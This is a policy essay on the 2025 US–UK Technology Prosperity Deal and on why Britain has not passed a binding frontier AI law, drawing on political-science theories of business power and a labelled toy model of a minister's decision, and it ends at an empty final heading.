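# The US–UK Technology Prosperity Deal and Britain's unwritten frontier AI law

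## What had Britain promised on frontier AI, and why did it want American investment?

On 18 September 2025, Britain and the United States signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence, nuclear power and quantum technology. American firms announced tens of billions of pounds of investment in Britain alongside the deal, much of it for data centres. The Labour government had taken office fourteen months earlier promising to regulate the companies that build the most powerful AI models, but by December 2026 Parliament had passed no such law. The government may have hesitated to regulate American firms because it needed American money, but that may be only part of the reason, or the timing may be a coincidence.

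### The promise

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Very few companies can afford to train them. In May 2026 The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI accounted for the vast majority of this work worldwide. All five are American, although Google's main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is headquartered in London.

In its 2024 general election manifesto, *Change*, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It did not name the companies, as the law firm Akin Gump noted in *UK Labour Party's Manifesto Introduces Regulation of AI* (2024). Any plausible list would have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and probably Microsoft, Meta and xAI. In practice, a British law on frontier AI would therefore regulate American companies.

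Labour had promised binding rules, meaning duties that Parliament sets in law and backs with penalties. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government had relied on voluntary commitments, under which developers agreed to let a government institute test their new systems before public release. The law firm Pinsent Masons singled out Labour's pledge before the election as a departure from that approach.

As Labour's shadow science secretary, Peter Kyle had suggested that developers might have to report plans to train models beyond certain capabilities, run safety tests under independent oversight, and keep strict information security. In February 2024 he also proposed a statutory code that would require them to share test data, according to the law firm Bird & Bird in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. Another firm, Osborne Clarke, in *What will the next UK government do about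 regulating and supporting AI?*, understood that Labour would keep the existing voluntary codes and make sure companies followed them.

This was a modest plan, far narrower than the European Union's AI Act. Its narrowness spared almost every British business and put the whole burden on a few very rich firms, some of which Britain also wanted as investors.

The new government's first King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the ministers' legislative programme, followed on 17 July 2024. In the UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), ministers promised to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", which would "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". A bill is named in square brackets after each of the promises on either side, on employment rights and English devolution, but not after the AI promise. In *Britain’s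 new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models*, for Reuters, Coulter counted more than 35 bills in the programme and reported that the government had stopped short of proposing a specific AI law. So the pledge had softened, from introducing regulation to looking for a suitable way to do so, more than a year before the two countries signed the deal.

### Testing by consent

In place of a law, Britain had the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as help with chemical weapons or cyber-attacks. The Conservatives founded it as the AI Safety Institute. Kyle, by then science and technology secretary, renamed it on 14 February 2025 and narrowed its remit to risks with security implications. His department, DSIT, announced the change in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for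 Change*. The release also announced an agreement with Anthropic, one of the companies the promised law would have bound, on using AI to help the economy grow.

According to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026), the AI Security Institute (AISI) had more than 100 researchers by January 2026, had tested 30 frontier models, and had received £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review. But it works with what developers choose to give it. In an account of its work with Anthropic and OpenAI, AISI credited the two companies with providing the access it needed, including tools and safeguard details that they do not publish. AISI has no statutory powers, as City AM pointed out in *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy*, so it cannot demand access to a model, delay a release or fine a company that declines to take part.

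The weakness became clear in September 2026, when the legal publisher Mondaq carried a commentary on Anthropic's decision not to submit its model Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI for pre-release testing. In *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, Infosecurity Magazine said AISI's work was interrupted because the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing such models. Testing had resumed by 12 October. On either account, AISI had no legal power to insist on testing. A statutory duty to submit models would have changed Anthropic's position, but perhaps not the Trump administration's.

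In its *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025), published in January 2025, the UK government promised to consult on legislation covering the next generation of the most powerful models. It also said it intended to make AISI a statutory body. The timetable for both was spring 2025. More than a year later, an opinion piece in Computer Weekly, *The upcoming King's Speech*, complained that there was still neither a bill nor a consultation.

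### Growth, and whose money

Labour organised its programme around five "missions", the first of which was economic growth. The manifesto's pledge of binding AI regulation appears in the chapter on growth, on the same page as promises to support the AI industry and remove planning barriers to new data centres. Nothing there suggests that the party expected these aims to conflict.

Within days of the election, the government commissioned Matt Clifford, a technology investor, to write a national AI strategy. The strategy, published on 13 January 2025 as the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), made 50 recommendations, and Keir Starmer, the prime minister, endorsed it. Clifford thought that AI could do more than anything else to help the government achieve its missions, above all growth, but that Britain would need far more computing power.

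He divided that computing power ("compute") into three parts. Sovereign compute belongs to the public sector or is at its disposal, and he expected it to be the smallest share. Domestic compute is located in Britain but belongs to private companies. International compute is what Britain can use abroad through agreements with friendly countries. For domestic compute, he wrote, "crowding in private and international capital is critical" because, as he explained elsewhere in the plan, Britain is a medium-sized country with tight public finances.

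His main way to attract the capital was the AI Growth Zone, an area where the state offers data-centre builders better access to electricity and faster planning approval. Ministers chose Culham in Oxfordshire, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, as the first zone. They wanted a private partner to build a 100-megawatt data centre there that might grow to 500 megawatts. A year later there were five zones, in Oxfordshire, North Wales, South Wales, North East England and Lanarkshire, and the government credited them with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs.

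In an infographic published the same day, the UK government put all investment pledged since January 2025 at £68 billion. It had committed £2 billion of public money to expand compute, and up to £500 million more to back British AI companies. The comparison is rough, because the £68 billion is the department's own count of pledges and the infographic does not break it down. Still, the total is about 34 times the public commitment to compute, which suggests that the government expected private investors to provide most of the money.

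Clifford did not write that the capital had to be American, but most of the companies with the cash to build data centres at this scale, and the customers to fill them, are American cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The specialised processors inside come mostly from Nvidia, a Californian company. Britain has Arm, a leading chip designer, and data-centre builders of its own. One of them, Nscale, promised $2.5 billion over three years in January 2025. But even a British builder has to buy most of its AI processors from American suppliers.

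Clifford saw the danger in this and advised the government to use a range of hardware suppliers in its public systems to avoid depending on one. By October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was putting it more starkly. He said in a speech, reported in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*, that companies abroad were developing much of the technology British security and public services would depend on, and called this a question of democratic power.

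Clifford gave ministers two pieces of advice on regulation that are not easy to reconcile. He called Britain's light approach a strength compared with more regulated jurisdictions and said they should be careful to preserve it. He also told them to quickly make clear how they would regulate frontier models, because clear rules give businesses the confidence to invest. In its response, the government took up the second argument and presented its future legislation as a source of "regulatory certainty" that would help growth. The law firm BCLP instead concluded from the package that AI rules would need to "support (and not hinder)" innovation, growth and investment.

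In the same month, the government reported that more than £25 billion of private investment in new British data centres had been announced since July 2024, all of it while the King's Speech promise stood. The prospect of an AI bill plainly did not keep that money away, which counts against the idea that investors were easily frightened. They may have thought a narrow law harmless or doubted that it would arrive, but the total doesn't show which.

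### The claim

The claim examined here is that tying growth to American capital made a binding AI law politically riskier for ministers. From January 2025 they based part of their economic programme on data centres that they could not build at the planned scale without American money and chips. The AI bill would also bind some of the firms involved, including Microsoft and Google. Every step towards the bill therefore put at risk plans that ministers had already announced, as well as good relations with Washington. The deal of September 2025 made the link between growth and American capital formal and public.

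The claim that the wish for American investment kept Britain from passing a frontier AI law has a weak form and a strong one. In the weak form, that wish was one reason among several, alongside scarce parliamentary time, disputes over copyright, and doubt about what to put in the bill. Evidence that ministers gave the investment some weight would be enough to support this. In the strong form, Britain would have had a law if there had been no deal. This is much harder to show, because it requires evidence that the other obstacles would have been overcome. The timing also counts against it, since City AM found no bill in sight and no published consultation in early September 2025, before the deal was signed. A defender of the strong form could point to Britain's dependence on American investment before the deal, but that would be an argument about Labour's whole growth strategy, of which the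 deal was only one part.

Voters seem unlikely to have been the obstacle. The same City AM article cited YouGov polling in which nearly four in five Britons supported a UK AI regulator, though such support is easy to express and may not change many votes. Explanations from within the party were vague. In December 2025, a Labour supporter of the law, writing in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, blamed "competing priorities" for the delay without saying which. That fits the weak form and most of the rival explanations equally well.

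### People and dates

Starmer led the government from July 2024 to July 2026. As his first science and technology secretary, Kyle was responsible for the AI bill, the Action Plan and AISI. He warned at the Munich Security Conference that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. Liz Kendall replaced him in September 2025, shortly before the deal, when he moved to the business department.

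Andy Burnham replaced Starmer on 20 July 2026, becoming Britain's sixth prime minister in a decade (Mahmood, 2026, *Andy Burnham’s cabinet*). Kyle and Kendall left the government. Narayan, a junior minister for AI and online safety under Starmer, became minister of state for artificial intelligence with a seat at the cabinet table (Eastern Eye, *Burnham keeps Mahmood and Nandy as Narayan joins cabinet*). On the same day Burnham abolished the science and technology department and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* described the reorganisation as contradictory because it promoted the AI brief but scrapped the ministry meant to deliver it.

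In August, Narayan still defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out legislation, eWeek reported in *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Burnham at first showed little interest in the subject. By December he had pledged to take personal charge of Britain's defence against AI risks, according to the Financial Times, as quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* Even then, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help, but announced no power to compel them.

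| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 June 2024 | Labour publishes its manifesto, with the pledge of binding regulation |
| 17 July 2024 | The King's Speech repeats the aim but names no AI bill |
| 13 January 2025 | The government publishes the AI Opportunities Action Plan and promises to consult on a frontier AI law |
| May 2025 | Britain and the United States agree the Economic Prosperity Deal, a framework on tariffs and trade |
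| September 2025 | Kendall succeeds Kyle as science and technology secretary |
| 18 September 2025 | Britain and the United States sign the Technology Prosperity Deal |
| December 2025 | Washington pauses the deal |
| 29 January 2026 | The government reports five AI Growth Zones and £28.2 billion of investment |
| 20 July 2026 | Burnham succeeds Starmer and abolishes the science and technology department |
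| 12 October 2026 | Narayan announces plans to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services, to deal with AI incidents |
| 30 November 2026 | Burnham calls for international guardrails on AI |

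## What does the deal say about AI regulation?

The Technology Prosperity Deal's text on AI regulation consists of a few phrases about "pro-innovation" policy and one item on the AI Security Institute. It does not mention Britain's AI bill, and no clause prevents Britain from passing one. A separate condition, which ties the whole deal to a trade agreement from earlier in the year, matters more to the prospects of a British AI law than anything the two governments wrote about AI.

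### The AI part, item by item

The signed text is the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*. In the preamble, the two governments cite their joint research, defence ties and "pro-innovation legal and regulatory regimes" as reasons they make good partners. That phrase describes the law at the time of signing, and neither government promised to leave its law unchanged.

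The AI part lists eight areas of cooperation, most of them about research, infrastructure and jobs. American and British science agencies intend to run joint programmes on biotechnology, precision medicine and fusion energy, work on automated laboratories, and give researchers computing time through existing public schemes in both countries. NASA and the UK Space Agency would develop AI models for space, including for missions to the Moon and Mars. Secure AI infrastructure and worker training get one line each.

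The governments also intend to promote exports of "the full stack of chips, data centers, and models". *US, UK tech deal reveals regulation, policy, safety ventures* (Hersey, 2025) connects this with the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's national strategy. The deal's text covers exports from both countries, but Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, mentioned only American exports in the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025): "the United States is exporting its world-class tech stack". The export item doesn't limit how Britain may regulate those models. It does mean that the British government would promote products whose makers would have new duties under the AI bill, but governments already both promote and regulate medicines and aircraft.

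The fourth item, "advancing pro-innovation AI policy frameworks", comes closest to regulation. The governments paired it with efforts to spread the use of American and British AI, but did not define the phrase, name an agency to carry it out or set a date. The drafters could evidently write specific commitments for regulators when both sides wanted them, as they did for nuclear power. On fusion, the governments intend to lead the development of "harmonized, responsible, pro-innovation policy and regulation". For fission reactors, they set targets of two years for design reviews and one year for site licences. The AI item does not use the words "harmonized" or "regulation" and has no target.

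The last item concerns AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The two institutes are to work towards best practice in measuring AI models and setting standards for them, better understand what the most advanced models can do, and exchange staff. Much of this was already under way. *The US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal* (Lentini and Adam, 2025), an analysis for the transatlantic trade body BritishAmerican Business, cites an April 2024 agreement under which the institutes were to develop tests together. The institutes had also worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to look for weaknesses in those companies' models.

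The White House announced that the deal "strengthens and refocuses" this partnership, but did not explain the new focus. It may be security, since "secure" and "security" recur in the AI part, while "safety" appears only in the nuclear part. That wording matches the narrower remit Kyle had given AISI in February 2025.

The AISI item places no duty on developers, and neither government promises the other's institute access to a model before or after release. When AISI's testing of American models was interrupted in September 2026, the memorandum contained nothing Britain could invoke.

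### Terms without obligations

Under the memorandum, neither government takes on legally binding obligations or commits to spend money. They are to cooperate "within the framework of applicable national legislation". Either government can leave by written notice, and if they cannot agree on a date, the exit takes effect after 180 days. Ministers are to set up a working group within six months of the memorandum taking effect, and to review progress every year.

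*Deconstructing the UK-US Tech Prosperity 'Deal'*, a column in Computer Weekly, concluded from these terms that it was no deal at all and compared it to "vapourware", software that a company announces but never ships. BritishAmerican Business was friendlier but had a similar complaint. Lentini and Adam counted 27 commitments in the memorandum and found that it lacked clear timelines and measurable targets for each of them. They also learned that the two governments had exchanged some implementation guides without publishing them. Those guides may be purely administrative, but they are a reason for caution about any conclusion drawn from the public text alone.

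### The condition

The memorandum takes effect "alongside substantive progress being made to formalize and implement" the Economic Prosperity Deal, the tariff and trade framework of May 2025. That framework is itself not legally binding, and either country can end it by written notice. The White House's *General Terms for the United States of America and the United Kingdom* (2025) outlines the framework, but it settled only a few tariffs and left the rest for negotiation.

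The UK government's *Update on the UK-US Economic Prosperity Deal (EPD)* (2025) records the two sides' progress as of June. The CBI, Britain's main employers' body, noted the status of steel on the day of signing.

| Subject | Terms of May 2025 | Last reported position before the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | The US admits 100,000 British vehicles at a 10% tariff | Trump signed the order in June; the rate had been 27.5% |
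| Beef | Each country opens a quota of 13,000 tonnes to the other | Britain was preparing legislation; the US had until January 2026 |
| Ethanol | Britain admits 1.4 billion litres free of duty | Britain was preparing legislation |
| Steel and aluminium | The US sets a quota at its ordinary tariff rates once Britain meets supply-chain conditions | No deal to remove steel tariffs by 18 September; British steel paid 25% |
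| Medicines | The two sides negotiate preferential treatment | Still under negotiation in June |
| Digital trade | The two sides negotiate an "ambitious set" of provisions | Absent from the June update |

The May terms also did not settle some large questions. Chorlins (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, listed two of them: the 10% American tariff on almost all British goods, and Britain's Digital Services Tax, a 2% levy on the UK revenues of large search, social media and marketplace firms.

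When Starmer and Trump signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, the agreement it depended on was half finished. The text sets no test or deadline for "substantive progress" and names no one to decide whether the two sides have made enough.

This gives Washington leverage. If American negotiators want Britain to change a tax, for example, they can say that the trade agreement has not moved far enough and withhold cooperation on AI, nuclear power and quantum technology until it does. They would not have to withdraw from the memorandum, which would mean formal notice and possibly a six-month wait. Britain could not accuse them of a breach, because the memorandum creates no obligations. Britain formally has the same option and could use it over steel, for instance. But Washington sets the tariffs that Britain wants lowered, so it can slow the trade agreement and then cite the slow progress as a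 reason to withhold cooperation.

Business groups seem to have treated the condition as a formality. The CBI expected the ministerial working group by April 2026, and Lentini and Adam by mid-March. Both dates fit a six-month period counted from the signing, but the period starts only when the memorandum becomes operative.

Washington paused the deal in December 2025. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, reported that it had only partly revived by October 2026, with the two sides still stuck over the Digital Services Tax and online safety rules. The memorandum mentions neither. In autumn 2025, Just Security's *Trading Sovereignty for Scale?* reported that Kendall had confirmed the deal excluded digital tax. She was right about the text, but the condition let Washington bring the tax in through the trade agreement.

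To do the same with an AI law, American negotiators would first have to present it as a trade matter, because the May terms do not mention AI. The obvious place for it would be under digital trade, a heading the terms leave undefined. Neither document shows that they planned to do this.

It is also unclear how much Britain would lose from a suspension. The memorandum commits no money and does not include the companies' investment pledges, so a suspension would not by itself cancel any data centres. The threat of suspension gives strong leverage only if ministers believe that the investment, or tariff relief, depends on the deal continuing.

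### Would a frontier AI law contradict it?

One can read the deal as a signal that Britain will not legislate on AI. Lentini and Adam describe the US administration that signed it as having a "light-touch, innovation-first stance" on AI, and Kratsios praised the deal for "advancing pro-innovation policies worldwide". If "pro-innovation" means what Washington meant by it, new statutory duties on American developers would fit the deal badly. Britain's recent conduct also supports this reading. Just Security noted that Britain had joined the United States in declining to sign the international statement on AI at the Paris summit in February 2025, and had since delayed its AI bill.

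Some business readers did see such a message in the deal, or hoped to. The law firm Simmons & Simmons noted in its bulletin *AI View* (2025) that the memorandum stressed "regulatory alignment" between the two countries' pro-innovation AI frameworks. The British technology trade body techUK also highlighted pro-innovation regulation and cooperation on rules and standards in *UK-US Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025), but warned that many details remained undefined. The CBI called the inclusion of AI policy frameworks "particularly encouraging". Lentini and Adam went furthest, seeing a chance for the two countries to develop "a more lenient, innovation-focused AI policy" if they balanced risks and safety. Some of their members feared that British policy might stifle innovation and wanted it to differ from the European Union's, especially where following EU rules could cause friction with Washington.

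The text gives this reading little support. The law firm wrote "alignment" where the governments had written of "advancing" their frameworks. Another firm, Hogan Lovells, took nearly the opposite view the day after the signing, advising in *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal* that the memorandum does not commit either government to change its policies or laws in specific ways. The governments also placed cooperation within "applicable national legislation", which leaves room for that legislation to change.

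The term "pro-innovation" doesn't rule out a law either. It has been associated with light regulation in Britain too, since Sunak's government used it in 2023 to describe its voluntary approach. But Labour was already presenting its frontier law as good for growth. Kendall could have introduced the AI bill the week after the signing and called it pro-innovation without contradicting anything Starmer had signed.

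The item on AISI would even have been of some use to her. A law requiring pre-release testing would need agreed ways to measure what a model can do, and the two institutes intend to work on those. But its use would have been limited, because the item fits a permanent system of voluntary testing just as well.

A frontier AI act would be legally compatible with every line of the memorandum. Whether the deal worked as a signal depends on how ministers and investors interpreted it. The reactions of trade bodies are weak evidence of that, because many of their members wanted light regulation anyway. BritishAmerican Business treated lenient policy as an opportunity the governments had yet to take, which suggests it did not think the deal had settled the matter. Some of the language may not have been written with Britain in mind, since the US later signed similar deals with Japan and South Korea.

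### What worried the critics

The deal's critics in autumn 2025 complained about dependence, but they did not point to a clause that would stop an AI law either. In RUSI's *A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector?*, two researchers at the London defence and security think tank warned that courting American technology firms might put British regulatory power at risk. They noted that the same firms had lobbied against Britain's online safety law and its digital tax. They thought the ceremony of the state visit had pushed aside the hard arguments over taxes, AI safety and data protection, and they could not tell what the companies had received in return for their money.

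According to an analysis in Just Security, the deal was a premature, though reversible, sacrifice of British sovereignty over AI. The analysis considered this especially surprising because Britain had strong research and talent to bargain with but negotiated as if it were weak. This argument concerns Britain's choice of partner and would apply whatever the clause on AI policy contained.

Technical standards may give the United States a more concrete way to influence British regulation. In ITPro's *'It’s a strikingly unequal partnership'*, Adnan Masood, an AI researcher at the technology company UST, said, "The UK gets capacity; the U.S. gets the standard." He meant that British buyers would come to depend on American chips, cloud services and tools. In the same article, Jim Piazza, of the IT firm Ensono, welcomed common standards because they would make it easier for sellers to show compliance.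 Hogan Lovells thought that British industries could gain a stronger voice in setting standards. If Parliament did pass a frontier AI law, its tests might well use methods that AISI had developed with CAISI. American officials would then have helped shape the British rules without having opposed them.

Supporters saw the dependence as partnership. In ITIF's *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal Demonstrates Digital Solidarity, Says Center for Data Innovation* (2025), Ayesha Bhatti argued that AI leadership among allies is not zero-sum, since Britain gained infrastructure and the United States gained a strong research partner and a wider reach for its own products. Crowell & Moring's *A Special Relationship Reboot?* (2025) reserved judgement until the investments produced results.

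In a Guardian comment piece, *The UK's £31bn tech deal with the US might sound great*, Davies (2025) thought the agreement aimed to bring in American investment and contained little to advance cooperation on AI safety. He wrote that the investing companies would expect something in return, though nobody yet knew what.

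## How could foreign investment hold back a law?

Davies expected the investing companies to want something in return. But investors can hold back a law without asking for anything, if ministers fear it would drive investment away. Political scientists call this structural power and have argued about it since the 1970s. A foreign government can also apply pressure, and a politician who has taken credit for an investment has personal reasons to protect it. These mechanisms can work at the same time, but they leave different evidence.

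### Structural power

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the classic account in "The Market as Prison" (1982), which Farrelly (2007) summarises in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*. A government cannot order companies to invest or hire, so it has to induce them. If ministers propose a rule that would make some kind of business less profitable, companies invest less or move abroad, the economy slows and people lose their jobs. Ministers foresee this and drop the proposal, or never make it. Lindblom saw this damage as an automatic punishment, which no company has to intend. Farrelly gives the example of doubling the minimum wage overnight, which some voters might like but no party would do.

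Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, used a mathematical model to test this argument and found it partly right. They concluded that once a government has the right taxes and transfers in place, it can divide consumption between workers and owners almost any way it likes without stopping private investment. A tax on what owners spend on themselves, for example, need not discourage them from investing. But investment falls while owners expect the policy and it has not yet taken effect, because they can take their money out and spend it before the tax arrives.

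Przeworski and Wallerstein's result is about redistribution, and safety duties may work differently. If it does carry over, investment suffers most when ministers keep promising a law and never pass it. That would support Clifford's advice to settle the rules for frontier AI quickly.

Lindblom's argument fits a frontier AI law less well than it fits a minimum wage. A higher minimum wage raises the cost of doing business in Britain, and a company can avoid that cost by leaving. The AI bill would place duties on the developers of models. If it covered every frontier model on sale in Britain, a developer that built its data centre in Norway would still owe the same duties, and could escape them only by giving up its British customers. If the bill covered only models trained in Britain, developers could easily avoid the duties by training their models elsewhere. Without a published bill, companies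 could not tell which kind of law they would face.

A company could still cancel a data centre in protest. Young, Banerjee and Schwartz (2018) studied executive-branch policymaking under President Obama and argued that campaign donations and lobbying were often not the main ways business influenced it. They wrote that companies sometimes held back investment while demanding policy changes, and called this a conscious "capital strike". A capital strike requires somebody to make a demand, so it should leave more evidence than the silent process Lindblom described.

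Ministers' belief that a law would drive investment away matters more than whether it really would. Fairfield (2016), in *Structural Power in Latin America*, put this belief at the centre of the theory of structural power. She noted that business regularly warns that higher taxes will hurt investment, but policymakers do not always believe it. They are more likely to when business has access to the media, technical expertise or close relationships with them. She called this capacity for political engagement instrumental power. Her earlier article, *Structural power in comparative political economy* (2015), argued that either structural or instrumental power can shape policy, but that business gets its way more consistently when it has both. Frontier AI developers know far more about their own models than officials do, which probably makes their warnings harder to dismiss.

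Investors also differ in how easily they can leave. An article on the political science site Good Authority, drawing on research by Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke, used this to explain why the American bank bailout was much less generous than the British one. *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics* (Culpepper 2016) pointed out that the largest American banks make most of their money in the United States, so they depend on the goodwill of American authorities. It concluded that governments and large firms depend on each other, since governments regulate the markets where the firms earn their income. Britain has some of this power over AI developers because they want British customers, but it has less than the United States or the European Union, whose markets are much larger.

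### Issue linkage

Stein (1980), in *The Politics of Linkage*, defined linkage as one state making its conduct on an issue depend on another state's behaviour in a different area. Typically, a government dislikes another country's rule and has no say over it, but controls something that country wants, such as a lower tariff. It then offers to cut the tariff if the rule changes, or threatens not to if the rule stays. Around 1970 the Nixon administration did something of this kind when it tied the return of Okinawa to Japanese limits on textile exports.

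Linking tariffs to the rule also changes who opposes it at home. A British carmaker has no obvious reason to care how AISI tests AI models, but if the US tariff on its cars depends on that testing, it will probably raise its objections with the business department.

The condition in the Technology Prosperity Deal gives Washington an easy way to make such a link, but American negotiators may not want to use it over AI. They can press only so many demands at once, and pushing on AI could mean conceding something on beef or digital tax. They would also have to object to the particular law, and they might not much mind a narrow duty to submit models for testing, especially if they wanted similar tests at home.

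### Regulatory chill

Lawyers first discussed regulatory chill in connection with investment treaties. Many of these treaties let a foreign company take a government to an international arbitration panel instead of the country's own courts. The worry is that officials who expect an expensive claim will weaken a rule, delay it or never propose it. In *Regulatory Chill and the Threat of Arbitration*, Tienhaara (2010) argued that legal scholars had often dismissed this idea too early, and that studying it required methods more familiar to political scientists.

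The same reasoning applies without arbitration. Officials might expect a tariff or a cancelled data centre instead, and shelve a rule before anyone has threatened them. Chill therefore overlaps with structural power and linkage, but it adds the possibility that a government retreats at the drafting stage, before outsiders know about the rule.

*Regulatory Chill and the Effect of Investor State Dispute Settlements* presents an economic model of arbitration in which chill occurs when the losses from a mismatched regulation are intermediate rather than very high. This is probably because a government facing very high losses regulates anyway and accepts the consequences. In ordinary times, a frontier AI law may well fall in the middle range, because much of the harm it should prevent is uncertain and in the future. A serious incident could quickly move it out of that range.

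### Credit for an investment

Lindblom was mainly concerned with damage to the economy, but a minister who has announced a data centre alongside a chief executive also has a reputation to protect. The minister gets most of the credit on the day of the announcement, years before anyone can check what the company has built. After that, the minister has more to lose than to gain, because if the company withdraws, opponents can quote the investment figure originally announced. The political loss can be much larger than the economic harm, since a data centre that would employ few people may still have been the minister's biggest announcement of the year.

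There is less theory about a minister's personal stake in investment pledges than about the other mechanisms. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* comes close when it applies Lindblom to Tesla's car factory in Brandenburg and the German state's social democratic government, but it deals more broadly with the privileged position of business. If the stake is personal, a change of minister should weaken it, because a successor can give up a predecessor's pledges more easily and can even blame the predecessor for believing them.

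### Before and after the money is spent

Foreign investors can lose bargaining power once they have committed their money. The American economist Raymond Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), and *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) sets out its steps. At first a company can choose between several countries, so a government has to offer it good terms. Once the company has built a mine or an oil field, it cannot move the investment elsewhere. Local competitors may also learn to do the same work, so the country needs the foreign company less. The government can then raise taxes, add conditions or, at the extreme, seize the company's assets. Scholars used the theory to explain why developing countries nationalised so many foreign-owned mines and oil fields in the 1970s.

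Data centres seem to fit the theory well. A company first announces how much it will invest, then secures land, planning permission and a grid connection, and installs the processors near the end. Until then it can redirect much of the money, because the processors are among the most expensive parts and would work just as well in another country. If Vernon was right, ministers have the least bargaining power between the pledge and the data centre's opening. That gives them a reason to delay an AI law until the companies have built, but much less reason to abandon it.

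Evidence since 1971 has mostly contradicted Vernon. Eden and colleagues reported that such bargains seldom became obsolete in practice, particularly in high-technology manufacturing. A company that keeps offering new investment keeps the government dependent on it. AI companies can do this easily because processors go out of date within a few years, so their owner has to decide whether to replace them, and because developers often build large sites in stages, as the government hoped they would at Culham. Even after opening its first building, a company can threaten not to build the next one.

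Eden and colleagues describe two cases in which foreign companies kept or gained power over a government after investing. In Canada, foreign oil companies that already had wells there defeated the government's National Energy Program by moving their rigs abroad, cancelling new investments and getting the US government to act on their behalf. In Mexico, the government was in its strongest position when foreign carmakers first arrived, because they wanted access to the Mexican market. The carmakers gained power later, after they had built close ties with local suppliers and distributors. If data centres turn out to be more like Mexican car plants than Chilean copper mines, Britain should legislate early, while companies still want planning permission and grid connections, because a law would be harder to pass later.

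### A minister's calculation

The practical rule that Farrelly drew from Lindblom was to push through a reform when its likely benefits outweigh the likely punishments. A simple model makes this more exact. A minister legislates if

B > D + p×V + q×T

B is the political benefit of the law, and D is its domestic downside, including the parliamentary time it takes and quarrels inside the government. The chance that the law drives away pledged investment is p, and V is the political value of that investment. The chance that the United States retaliates in trade is q, and T is the harm the retaliation would do.

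Following Fairfield, p and q are the chances as the minister sees them, and they include only what the law adds. If a company would have cancelled a data centre anyway because it could not get electricity, losing it is not an effect of the law.

Structural power works through p and V, and linkage works through q and T. Taking credit for an investment raises V. If Vernon was right, p falls as companies build. Regulatory chill occurs when the minister estimates that p and q are high enough to justify stopping the law, and does so before anyone has made a threat.

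The numbers in this table are invented, in arbitrary units of political cost, and are not estimates of the real quantities.

| Invented case | B | D | p | V | q | T | Total cost | Law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 50 | 30 | 0.20 | 30 | 0.10 | 40 | 40 | Yes |
| After the deal | 50 | 30 | 0.20 | 70 | 0.10 | 120 | 56 | No |
| After the deal, minister sees almost no risk | 50 | 30 | 0.01 | 70 | 0.01 | 120 | 31.9 | Yes |
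| After the deal and a serious AI incident | 70 | 30 | 0.20 | 70 | 0.10 | 120 | 56 | Yes |
| Before the deal, high domestic cost | 50 | 50 | 0.20 | 30 | 0.10 | 40 | 60 | No |

Before the deal, the total cost is 30 + 6 + 4 = 40, which is less than the benefit of 50, so the minister legislates. The deal raises V from 30 to 70, because the minister has announced more investment, and T from 40 to 120, because there is more cooperation to lose. With the same p and q, the total cost rises to 30 + 14 + 12 = 56, which is more than the benefit, so the minister drops the law.

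A minister who puts both p and q at one in a hundred would still legislate after the same deal. The deal raises this minister's total cost from 30.7 to 31.9, which is too little to change the decision. Large pledges and an important trade relationship are therefore not enough to show that the deal held back a law without evidence that ministers thought they might lose them.

If p and q are equal, B is 50 and D is 30, then before the deal the minister gives up the law only when both chances are above about 29%. After the deal, that threshold falls to about 11%. The deal can therefore change the minister's decision even if nobody becomes more afraid.

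A rise in B, the benefit, can outweigh all of this. In the invented case, an AI incident lifts B to 70, and the minister legislates although the risks are no smaller. Fairfield described something similar in Chile, where the business owners in the top 1% received more than 22% of national income but paid average effective tax rates of roughly 15%. Mass student protests in 2011 and 2012 broke business's implicit veto over tax policy, and in 2014 President Bachelet introduced a sweeping reform. But no comparable movement campaigned for the reform while the government was negotiating it, and business won important concessions, largely because of worries about investment. This suggests that public alarm about AI has to last until Parliament votes.

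Britain passes no law in the case with a high domestic cost, even without a deal, and none in the ordinary case after the deal. The absence of an AI law is therefore not enough to show which case applies.

The model leaves out some of the choices ministers have, such as delaying the law or writing a weaker one that lowers p and q along with B. Also, p and q are not always independent, because companies can ask Washington to intervene, as the oil companies did in Canada.

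### The trouble with silence

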